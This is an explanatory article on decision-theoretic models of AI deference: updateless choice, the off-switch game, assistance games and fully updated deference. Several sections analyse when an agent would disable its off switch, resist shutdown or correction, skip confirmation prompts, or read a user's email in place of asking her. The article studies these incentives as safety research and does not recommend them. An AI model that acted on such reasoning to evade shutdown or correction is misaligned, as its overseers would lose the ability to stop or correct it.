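# Formal models of deference between an AI agent and its human overseer

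## What do deference and updateless choice mean?

Formal models of deference use decision theory and game theory to describe when an AI agent would let a human make a choice that the agent could have made itself. The human is the overseer, the person or body entitled to instruct, correct or stop the agent. Economists call this party the principal.

Researchers in AI safety began studying deference because a capable agent has a reason to resist people who want to stop it or change it. An agent reaches almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and keeps that goal. Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, cites Stephen Omohundro's version of this argument, that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, but thinks it doesn't apply to some kinds of agent.

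### Utility, belief and a bed of tomatoes

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows which outcome an act will bring, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the act's expected utility, and in the standard theory a rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives any evidence. Updating means replacing the prior with the probabilities that hold given the evidence received.

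Suppose Ruth goes away for August and her neighbour Karl looks after her tomatoes. She has left a note telling him to water them every evening. One evening, Karl finds the bed soaked after a day of heavy rain. Ruth wants as many kilos of tomatoes as possible, and Karl wants whatever Ruth wants, so kilos can serve as the utility. The bed will yield 10 kilos if he leaves it alone, but only 8 if he waters it, because some roots will rot. Karl is also tempted to prune the plants hard, which will yield 14 kilos if hard pruning suits this variety and none if it doesn't.

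At the start of the summer, Karl gave a probability of 0.5 to pruning suiting the variety. Then he saw a hard-pruned plant of the same kind thriving in another garden. He would expect to see this with probability 0.9 if pruning suits the variety and 0.1 if it doesn't, so his probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Ruth started at 0.05. If she had seen the same plant, her probability would have risen only to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32.

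| What Karl does | Expected kilos, by Karl's beliefs | Expected kilos, by Ruth's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Waters the bed | 8 | 8 |
| Prunes hard | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Leaves the bed alone | 10 | 10 |

If Karl follows what Ruth *says*, he waters. If he follows what she *values* and uses his own beliefs to work out how to get it, he prunes. If he does what she *would want him to do, given what she believes*, he goes home. The answers differ even though nobody in the story is selfish or confused about the goal.

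Researchers call the second approach value learning. The machine infers the human's utility function and maximises it according to its own beliefs. The third approach is close to policy alignment, which Abram Demski proposed in *Policy Alignment* (2018). Under policy alignment, the agent does what scores best by the human's beliefs and utilities taken together. Demski argues that value learning can go against the human's wishes even when the machine has the utility function exactly right, as Karl does here.

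People disagree about whether that counts against value learning. A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner doesn't know that it knows them and would rather it didn't buy. Demski replied that it depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets. An owner who thinks they are well calibrated will like the policy of buying in such cases, but one who thinks they are unreliable has no reason to want the purchase. Similarly, in the garden example, pruning is better than leaving the bed alone if its chance of success is above 10/14, about 71 percent. If Ruth trusts Karl's judgment about plants, his confidence alone might convince her that the chance is that high. The third approach therefore lets the agent act on knowledge the overseer lacks, but how freely it can do so depends on the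 overseer's opinion of it. If that opinion is unfairly low, the overseer misses out on benefits the agent could have provided, such as a better tomato crop.

Deference means letting another party's judgement settle a choice you could have made yourself. Either party can defer. Karl defers to Ruth when he puts the shears back in the shed, and Ruth would defer to Karl if she told him to use his own judgement.

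Corrigibility is narrower than deference in one respect. A corrigible agent cooperates when its overseer corrects it or shuts it down, and doesn't resist or manipulate the overseer. Karl could prune all August on his own judgement and still be corrigible, provided that he stops when Ruth phones to stop him and doesn't talk her out of phoning. Conversely, an agent that defers on every small matter isn't corrigible if it resists being switched off. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an agent that also helps people find out whether they built the right system, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control of their resources.

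He also cares about why the agent stops. The agent he has in mind turns itself off because the overseer prefers it to, not because of new evidence or finely balanced incentives. In the off-switch game, a model in which an agent may act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide, the agent's choice depends on its incentives.

### Counterfactual mugging

Ruth's note was incomplete. With more thought, she would have written "water on dry evenings and leave the bed alone on wet ones". This is a policy, a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Here, as in most decisions, it makes no difference whether Karl adopts the policy in advance or waits to see the weather and then does what seems best, because both lead to the same act each evening.

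Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a decision problem in which Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega explains these rules to the agent and says the coin landed tails. The problem is whether the agent should pay.

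| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once tails is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the agent has seen tails and updated on it, heads has probability zero and only the loss of $100 remains. Nesov stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again and hears of the game only after the toss, so it had no chance to bind itself. With warning, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay, which would make paying cheaper than refusing even after tails. An agent that would sign such a contract beforehand but refuses to pay without one disagrees with its earlier self, although its preferences haven't changed.

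Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the online forum LessWrong, where much of this work appeared, attributes it to both standard theories: causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Agents that follow either theory refuse to pay Omega, though they would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked in advance. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that looks best from its prior, even when a different act looks best after it sees the evidence.

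Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is often wrong. With Nesov's sums, suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever policy the agent has. The paying policy is then worth 5,000*q* − 50 and the refusing policy 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an AI system's programmers, who know its inner workings, could well make imperfect but useful predictions of its behavior.

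Soares and Fallenstein also give a case in which the updateless agent's behavior seems less strange. A blackmailer who can read an agent's source code builds a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that decides only after receiving the threat will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, and so the blackmailer targets it. He doesn't threaten an agent whose policy is to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents which choose policies outperform agents which respond to each observation as it comes, wherever the two differ. That is true if the agents are judged by their expected payoff before they observe anything, but in the tails branch of Nesov's problem, the agent that pays ends up $100 poorer.

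Much of the philosophical disagreement is about which of these scores matters. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz criticises a close relative of updateless theory, partly through a case with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000, and a predictor has usually put a million dollars in the other only for people who will leave the $1,000 untouched. Schwarz holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever they contain. He grants that people who choose this way mostly end up with less, but he thinks irrationality is sometimes rewarded and that a theory of rational choice shouldn't change to accommodate this. Someone building an agent is in a different position, because they choose before the toss. They can accept everything Schwarz claims about the person in front of the boxes and still prefer to build an agent that leaves the $1,000.

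Another worry is that an updateless agent's choice depends heavily on its prior probabilities, and later evidence doesn't reduce their influence in the usual way. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a commenter invented a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If an agent must fix its policy before it knows which predictor it will meet, and No-mega has probability *p*, then paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so refusing is better once *p* passes about 0.33. Others replied that the problem stipulates only Omega. That is a fair defence of the puzzle, but it doesn't remove the agent's dependence on its prior.

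### Wei Dai's proposal

The idea of judging acts from an earlier standpoint is older than these puzzles. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces it to David Gauthier in 1989. The paper calls this the *ex ante* perspective, which judges an act by what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it faced the problem.

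Wei Dai turned updateless choice into a design for a machine in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An AI's decision algorithm receives an input, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs this algorithm. The agent doesn't know which program its world is, so it assigns a probability to each candidate and a utility to each way the candidates might run. For each possible output to the present input, it works out how all the candidate worlds would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

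The agent never excludes a world from consideration because the evidence has ruled it out. In Dai's version of the mugging, which swaps heads and tails and starts the agent with $100, an agent that pays ends with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both. The difference is $4,950, which matches Nesov's figure.

An updateless agent can still learn. When no predictor or copy of the agent links one branch of events to another, it behaves like an agent that updates. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, where the agent must state the probability that each ball drawn will be red and scores points for accuracy. After one red ball, the answer with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is 4/9, which is also the answer updating would give.

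The name "updateless decision theory" came later. The *Timeline of decision theory*, a web chronology, dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that its original text doesn't use the term.

Dai's first version chose a single action, the best output for the input at hand as judged from the prior, a flaw he corrected in 2010. The problem appears when two copies of one agent are in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2. Each sends the letter A or B, and each receives $10 if the letters differ and nothing if they match. Each copy finds that A is best if the other sends B, and B is best if the other sends A. If both break the tie alike, they send the same letter and get nothing.

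The corrected version chooses a whole policy. There are four plans for the two rooms, two of them pay $10, and both copies, running the same search, settle on the same one, say A in room 1 and B in room 2. Each then looks at the number on its door. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a plan *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where the sum runs over every possible course of events *E*, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is its utility. The agent finds the *f* with the highest value before it looks at any input, and from then on only looks up what *f* prescribes.

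A drawback of updateless choice is the number of policies the agent has to compare. In the setting of *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), an agent with two possible actions and a yes-or-no observation at each of ten steps has 1,023 situations to plan for, and therefore 2 to the power of 1,023 possible policies.

Within days of Dai's original post, a comment beneath it proposed a simpler rule based on deference, "do what my creator would want me to do." The agent imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write down the best output for every input, then returns the entry for the present one. An agent that follows this rule pays Omega, since its creator would have wanted it to. Another commenter jokingly called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The name fits because the agent chooses from its creator's standpoint instead of that of its own past self, and it may not share its creator's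 beliefs and may know them only roughly.

Can engineers give an AI agent a decision procedure that makes it act as its overseer would want? The agent might do so because deferring is its best move in a game with the overseer, or because it picks its policy from the overseer's point of view. Does such a procedure still work once the agent knows more than the overseer, or if it starts from a different prior?

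## Why would an agent let a person switch it off?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up an agent's reason to disable its off switch as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models this choice as a game and finds that a rational agent would leave the switch alone if it wants what the human wants, is unsure what that is, and treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about it.

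### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. In an assistance game, a human and a machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines these games formally. Each game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and parameter θ, which describes the human's preferences. Both players know the distribution of the draw, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

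The human therefore has a reason to teach. Suppose a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Russell works through the case of θ = 0.49 in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019).

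If the person were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one staple and one paperclip, worth $1.00. But a robot that sees her make two staples concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00, which is $4.08 more.

Larger assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the human. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call the general problem intractable for a robot that must compute its strategy as it goes. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier small-scale studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has roughly 10^400. The off-switch game avoids this difficulty because each player makes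 at most one decision.

### The game and its proof

The agent is considering one action, which is worth *U* to the human. The agent has only a probability distribution over *U*, while the human is assumed to know *U* exactly. That assumption can fail when the agent has private information.

The agent moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human and act immediately, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of zero. Or it can tell the human what it proposes to do and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or switches it off.

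| Agent's move | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Waits | 0 | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the agent proceed when *U* is zero or more and switches it off when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0, so its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], compared with E[*U*] for acting and 0 for the agent switching itself off. Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, the expected value of waiting can't be lower than that of either alternative. If the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

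The proof works even if the agent is almost sure that the action is good, but it depends on the link between the human's choice and *U*. If the human pressed the switch at random and let the agent proceed with probability *q*, waiting would be worth *q*E[*U*]. This is never more than the better of acting and switching off, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

Suppose an agent that manages someone's computer is considering deleting a folder of old photographs. Deleting it is worth +10 to the owner if she no longer wants the photographs and −10 if she does. The agent believes there is a probability *p* that she no longer wants them. The owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case.

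If the agent deletes the folder at once, its expected payoff is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. If it asks and waits, it gains 10 when the owner rightly approves and loses 10 when she wrongly approves, so its expected payoff is 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is below 1 − *p*.

| | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
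| Wait for an owner who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Error rate at which waiting stops being better than deleting | 40% | 5% |

The agent's chance of being wrong if it deletes the folder is 1 − *p*, so in this example it defers only to an owner who errs less often than the agent expects to. If the owner errs one time in ten, an agent that is 60 percent sure will defer, but one that is 95 percent sure will not.

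Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly confident about the photographs reasons the same way as the car, and it can't tell from its own reasoning that its confidence is mistaken.

### Human error

For human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a *noisily rational* human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She lets the agent proceed with probability

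π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin toss. They also assume that the agent's belief about *U* is a normal distribution, a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the agent's next best option is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

Here *C* is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess, and π′, the slope of π, measures how much more likely she is to let an action proceed when it is slightly better. The first term is what the agent gains because her corrections depend on how good the action is, and the second is what it would lose if they were random.

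For example, when β = 1, the human lets an action worth 1 proceed 73 percent of the time and stops an action worth −3 about 95 percent of the time. If the agent's belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, waiting is worth about 0.87 and acting is worth 1, so it acts. If the standard deviation is 2, waiting is worth about 1.21, so the agent waits. The human is equally unreliable in both cases, so the agent waits in the second case only because it is more uncertain.

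Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the effect of designing an agent to be more uncertain about what a customer wants than its evidence warrants. The added uncertainty made the agent more willing to wait for the customer's decision, but beyond a point it also made the agent less useful. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from, because an agent that doesn't know what people want is also bad at choosing what to propose.

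The normal distribution and the particular error curve are convenient assumptions, and a person's mistakes needn't follow either. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the agent's best move depends on only five numbers, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of error:

- *p*, the probability that the action is good for the human
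- *G*, the average gain if it is good
- *L*, the average loss if it is bad
- *r*₊, the probability that the human decides correctly if it is good
- *r*₋, the probability that the human decides correctly if it is bad

Acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and waiting is worth *p* *r*₊ *G* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₋)*L*. (Their theorem as printed has *r*₋ where it should have 1 − *r*₋, but the proof has the correct term.) Waiting is better than acting when

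(1 − *p*) *r*₋ *L* > *p* (1 − *r*₊) *G*,

which means that the losses the human would prevent outweigh the gains she would block.

The kind of error the owner makes therefore matters as well as the amount. For the agent that is 95 percent sure about the photographs, deleting at once is worth 9. If the owner approves nearly everything, never blocking a good deletion and stopping only 20 percent of bad ones, waiting for her is worth 9.1. If she is nervous and stops every bad deletion but also 20 percent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 7.6. The agent therefore asks the first owner but bypasses the second, even though the second would never lose a photograph she wanted.

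The agent also has more reason to wait when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a wrong deletion is worth −100 instead of −10 because the photographs are the only copies. Deleting at once is then worth 4.5, while waiting for an owner who errs 10 percent of the time in both directions is worth 8.05. The agent now tolerates an error rate of up to about 34 percent, compared with 5 percent before. So a confident agent may still defer to a fallible person when a mistake would be harmful enough, provided that it knows about the harm.

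Wängberg and colleagues describe a mistaken human as someone who minimises her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial. The description is odd, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because the human has only two options and choosing the wrong one minimises her utility. Their more substantial criticism is that the agent in that model never learns the human's preferences.

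### Learning from choices first

Benavoli and colleagues add a step in which the agent learns the human's preferences from her choices. They use a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends a message, and the other reads the message and acts. Here the message is a list of the human's choices. In their example, she compares pairs of risottos with different amounts of butter, and the agent uses her answers to estimate how much she likes every amount. It makes these estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty. The agent then considers a new recipe and can use it at once, keep the old one or defer to her.

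The human in this model is boundedly rational. She compares the recipes with random error, so she often confuses two she likes about equally but seldom confuses a good one with a bad one. The agent's best move depends on whether she makes such errors and whether it is uncertain about her preferences.

| | Agent certain of her preferences | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no errors | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
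| Human makes errors | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the agent is uncertain enough, given how often she errs |

Benavoli and colleagues also looked at what happens if messages inconvenience the human. An agent that is certain of her preferences then never defers, even if she never errs, because asking would inconvenience her without telling the agent anything new. An uncertain agent defers only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the inconvenience. In the photograph example with *p* = 0.95, a perfectly reliable answer improves the agent's expected result only from 9 to 9.5, so the agent deletes the folder without asking if the interruption lowers the owner's result by more than 0.5. An agent therefore has a reason to stop sending confirmation prompts to someone who gets annoyed by them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch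 shouldn't penalise messages.

In 1,000 simulated games, Benavoli and colleagues gave an agent 30 noisy choices and compared four ways of estimating the human's preferences. An agent that kept only its single best guess never deferred. The other three methods kept track of uncertainty and led to similar decisions, even though some were approximations that needed less computation. The researchers take this as a reason to build agents only on models that represent their own uncertainty. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it isn't evidence about how any deployed system behaves. They also count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a strong interpretation when an agent has only tried a new recipe without asking.

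### The value of information

Behind all these results is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent can either choose now or first receive some free evidence and then choose. If it chooses now, it expects the value of the act that looks best at present. If it waits, it will pick the best act given whatever evidence arrives. Good proved that

Σ Pr(*E*) · max E[*f* | *E*] ≥ max E[*f*],

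where the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence *E* and each maximum is over the available acts *f*. The reason is simple. The agent could ignore the evidence and do what it was going to do anyway, which would give it the same expected value as choosing now. Picking the best act for each piece of evidence can only improve on that.

In the off-switch game, the agent values the off switch only for what it can learn from the human's decision, so its incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more confident. If the owner of the photographs never errs, asking her raises the expected payoff from 2 to 6 for the agent that is 60 percent sure, from 9 to 9.5 for the one that is 95 percent sure, and not at all for an agent that is completely sure.

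Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts these theorems but doubts that their assumptions will hold for the agents people build. He argues that an agent might not defer because it does not value learning, or because it values learning but is not certain that it will learn what the human really prefers.

### The agent might not value learning

Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by conditionalisation, the ordinary rule for revising probabilities, which Karl used when he saw the hard-pruned plant. Neth's first objection is that we can't count on either assumption.

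Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and many people seem to choose this way. An agent that does so can prefer not to look at evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading and the agent gives that possibility extra weight. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also avoid evidence. Neth thinks there may be good reasons to build such agents, since we might want them to share our caution.

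Updating by exact conditionalisation takes so much computation that a real agent can at best approximate it. A sophisticated agent would also realise that its own updating could go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that if an agent gives any nonzero probability to not conditionalising, it should refuse free information in some situations.

The original game's result doesn't need anything as strong as Good's theorem, which partly answers the objection. If the human never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U turns out to be. A very cautious agent can see this without calculating an expected utility, and it doesn't need to trust its own updating, because it won't act on the answer itself. Neth draws a similar distinction in a footnote. His first objection applies when the agent hears the human's answer and then decides for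 itself, so a designer can avoid much of it by connecting the answer directly to the switch.

When the human makes errors, caution can change the agent's choice, but not always in a dangerous direction. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the owner no longer needs the photographs, and she errs 10 percent of the time. Waiting has an expected value of +1, so an ordinary agent waits. A cautious agent might start from the worst outcome, −10, and weight each possible improvement by the *square* of its probability. It has a 92 percent chance of at least 0 and an 18 percent chance of +10, so it values waiting at −10 + 10 × 0.92² + 10 × 0.18², or about −1.2. It therefore prefers to switch itself off, which is a failure to defer but causes no loss of photographs.

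There is also a partial reply on updating. Good's proof covers evidence that the agent learns for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended it to agents that update on uncertain evidence by a more general rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. So an agent can still value listening when it isn't quite sure what it heard. That doesn't help an agent that doubts whether it will follow the rule at all. But Neth's result is only that such an agent should refuse information in some situations, and it is unclear how often those would arise with an off switch.

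### The human's answer might be misleading

Neth's second objection is that the agent lacks perfect access to the human's preferences. The agent might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. This objection is harder to answer than the first because it applies even to an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions.

In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer always matches her preferences, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The gain is only 0.5, so Rob does better to book without asking if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time. If Rob is less confident and thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking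 is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, so he does better to ask unless her answer is misleading more than about 31 percent of the time.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an agent that learns from an answer is still free to act against it, while an agent that defers has to follow it. In the photographs example, the agent is 95 percent sure that the owner has no more use for them, and she errs 10 percent of the time. If she says no, the agent's probability that she has no more use for them falls only to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68 percent. Deleting them still looks better than leaving them, so an agent that is free to choose listens to her and then deletes the folder.

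One response is that an agent shouldn't defer to unreliable answers, as with the toddler in the car. Neth agrees that this can be sensible if the agent's prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning can look terrible if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the agent would defer and let people correct it. If the agent defers only when its prior is good, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

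Designers could try to build an agent that gives no probability to misleading answers, but Neth replies that it would misunderstand people and do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. They could instead accept that the agent will occasionally fail to defer. Neth thinks these failures might not be rare, and that even one could be catastrophic if the agent did something irreversible, such as carrying out Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. High stakes make an agent more willing to ask, as they did when the photographs were the only copies, but this doesn't help if the agent's prior gives almost no weight to the possibility that people would mind an orange sky.

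Lazarski and Fisac give a case in which a bad prior and a poor model of the human together make correction impossible. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot has to work out which of two shapes the person wants. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if she were working alone. Under that assumption, she is certain to place the next block at the side if she wants the first shape, and has a probability of one half of doing so if she wants the second. If she places it there, a robot that gave the first shape a probability of *b* raises it to 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

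If *b* starts at 0.25, it rises only to 0.4. The robot still thinks she probably wants the second shape, so it puts a block on top. If she had placed hers on top, the robot would have put one at the side, with the same result. Whenever *b* starts below one third, nothing she does can prevent the robot from building the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects the person to choose her moves partly to inform it, as the person who made one paperclip and one staple did. This robot reads the side block as a clear signal for the first shape. They prove that in a certain class of assistance games, one such move is enough to reveal the person's goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand. This answers part of Neth's worry, because a better model of the human can make up for a bad prior. But it works only where each goal has a move that can single it out, and a person who sends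 the wrong signal for some other reason could still mislead the robot.

In the game, the human's decision about the switch is the agent's only source of information about what she wants, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note is another limitation of their model. If there are other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide for itself. For example, the agent with the photographs could read the owner's email for a week instead of asking her. An agent that defers only to learn what she wants also has no reason to defer once it has learned it, which is called the problem of fully updated deference.

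## Does deference last once the agent has learned our goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deference doesn't last, because the agent can do better by avoiding shutdown until it has learned everything useful it can about people.

### An agent with three theories

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an agent that thinks humans are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The post also reports a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell.

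Suppose the agent scores 1 if it maximises the right utility function and 0 if it maximises a wrong one. Humans know what they want but are worse at getting it, so they score 0.7 on their own. If the agent watches them first, it identifies the right function 95 percent of the time.

| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guesses a function and maximises it | 0.33 |
| Lets the humans switch it off | 0.70 |
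| Stays on, watches the humans, then acts | 0.95 |

If guessing and shutting down were the only options, the agent would accept shutdown. More uncertainty would make it even more willing, because with a thousand equally likely functions a guess is worth only 0.001. The same reasoning applies after the agent has started to act. If a programmer runs for the off switch while the agent is making blue paperclips, blue paperclips now look like a mistake. A guess between the other two theories is worth 0.5, still less than the 0.7 from shutting down.

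However, watching and then acting is better than either. Adding more theories doesn't change this if the agent can still tell them apart by watching.

The agent may therefore resist shutdown even before it has learned anything. Suppose the humans will switch it off with probability *s* before it has finished watching them. Its expected value is 0.7*s* + 0.95(1 − *s*) if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch gains 0.25*s*, which is positive whenever *s* > 0. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would foresee this and protect itself from the start.

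This calculation assumes that the humans are no more likely to press the switch when the agent is wrong than when it is right. If they pressed it only when the agent was about to maximise a wrong function, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.985, more than disabling it. If they also stopped the agent in a fraction *e* of the cases where it was right, the value would be 0.985 − 0.285*e*, and the agent would leave the switch alone only if *e* was below about 12 percent. This limit falls as the agent expects to learn more from watching. It would be about 2.4 percent if watching identified the right function 99 percent of the time, and zero if watching always worked.

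The example also assumes that the humans carry on alone after shutdown, but they would probably repair the agent and restart it. An agent that expected the repaired version to score 0.97 would prefer shutdown to watching. But the agent judges the repaired version by the agent's own current theories. If the programmers want to replace all three theories because none of them is right, the agent will expect its successor to pursue the wrong goal and score badly.

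### Making human behavior uninformative

A designer could try to remove the third option by making the agent believe that human behavior reveals nothing about which function is right, so that watching humans would be no more useful than guessing.

Unfortunately, shutdown would lose its value too. The agent expected the humans to score 0.7 because it believed they would make blue paperclips if blue paperclips were right, and staples if staples were right. That same connection lets the agent learn from them. If the humans would make blue paperclips whatever the right function was, they would score only 0.33 on average, and the agent would have no reason to defer to them.

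Some compromise might score 0.7 under all three functions. If the humans always chose it, their behavior would be acceptable to the agent and still reveal nothing. But the agent could produce the compromise itself, and if it is more capable than the humans, it could probably find a better one.

Giving the agent uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't help. An agent that will always assign a probability of one third to each of *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃ maximises (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃)/3, which is a single fixed utility function. It has as much reason to resist correction as an agent that was certain of its goal from the beginning.

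### A game with a hundred rounds

The prospect of learning can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown even if its prior is fine and the human never errs. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the agent two possible actions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The agent proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game, the agent would have no reason to refuse. With 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on, doing nothing this round, and proposing the second action in the next.

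For instance, suppose the second action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round. If the agent shuts off, it gets 0. If it stays on and asks, it has a 50% chance of approval to take the action for 99 rounds, for an expected value of 49.5.

The proposed fix is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut off". She can then reject one action without ending the game, so the agent can infer from an order to shut off that she doesn't expect anything else it could do to be worthwhile. This restores the agent's willingness to shut down, but only if she uses the two signals correctly. Even without the fix, the failure is fairly mild, since the agent that ignored the order to shut off waited instead of taking the action she had rejected.

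### Obedience and performance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how an agent's obedience changes as it learns. In its version of an assistance game, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Some of her orders are bad, and the robot treats them all as evidence about her preferences.

They define two quantities:

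- *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- *Autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot expects to earn compared with following every order.

A robot's autonomy advantage is how much better it does for the human than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of the human's preferences given all her orders so far, has an expected advantage of at least zero. This robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. As a robot's estimate of her preferences approaches the truth, it ends up following her orders only when they are the best available.

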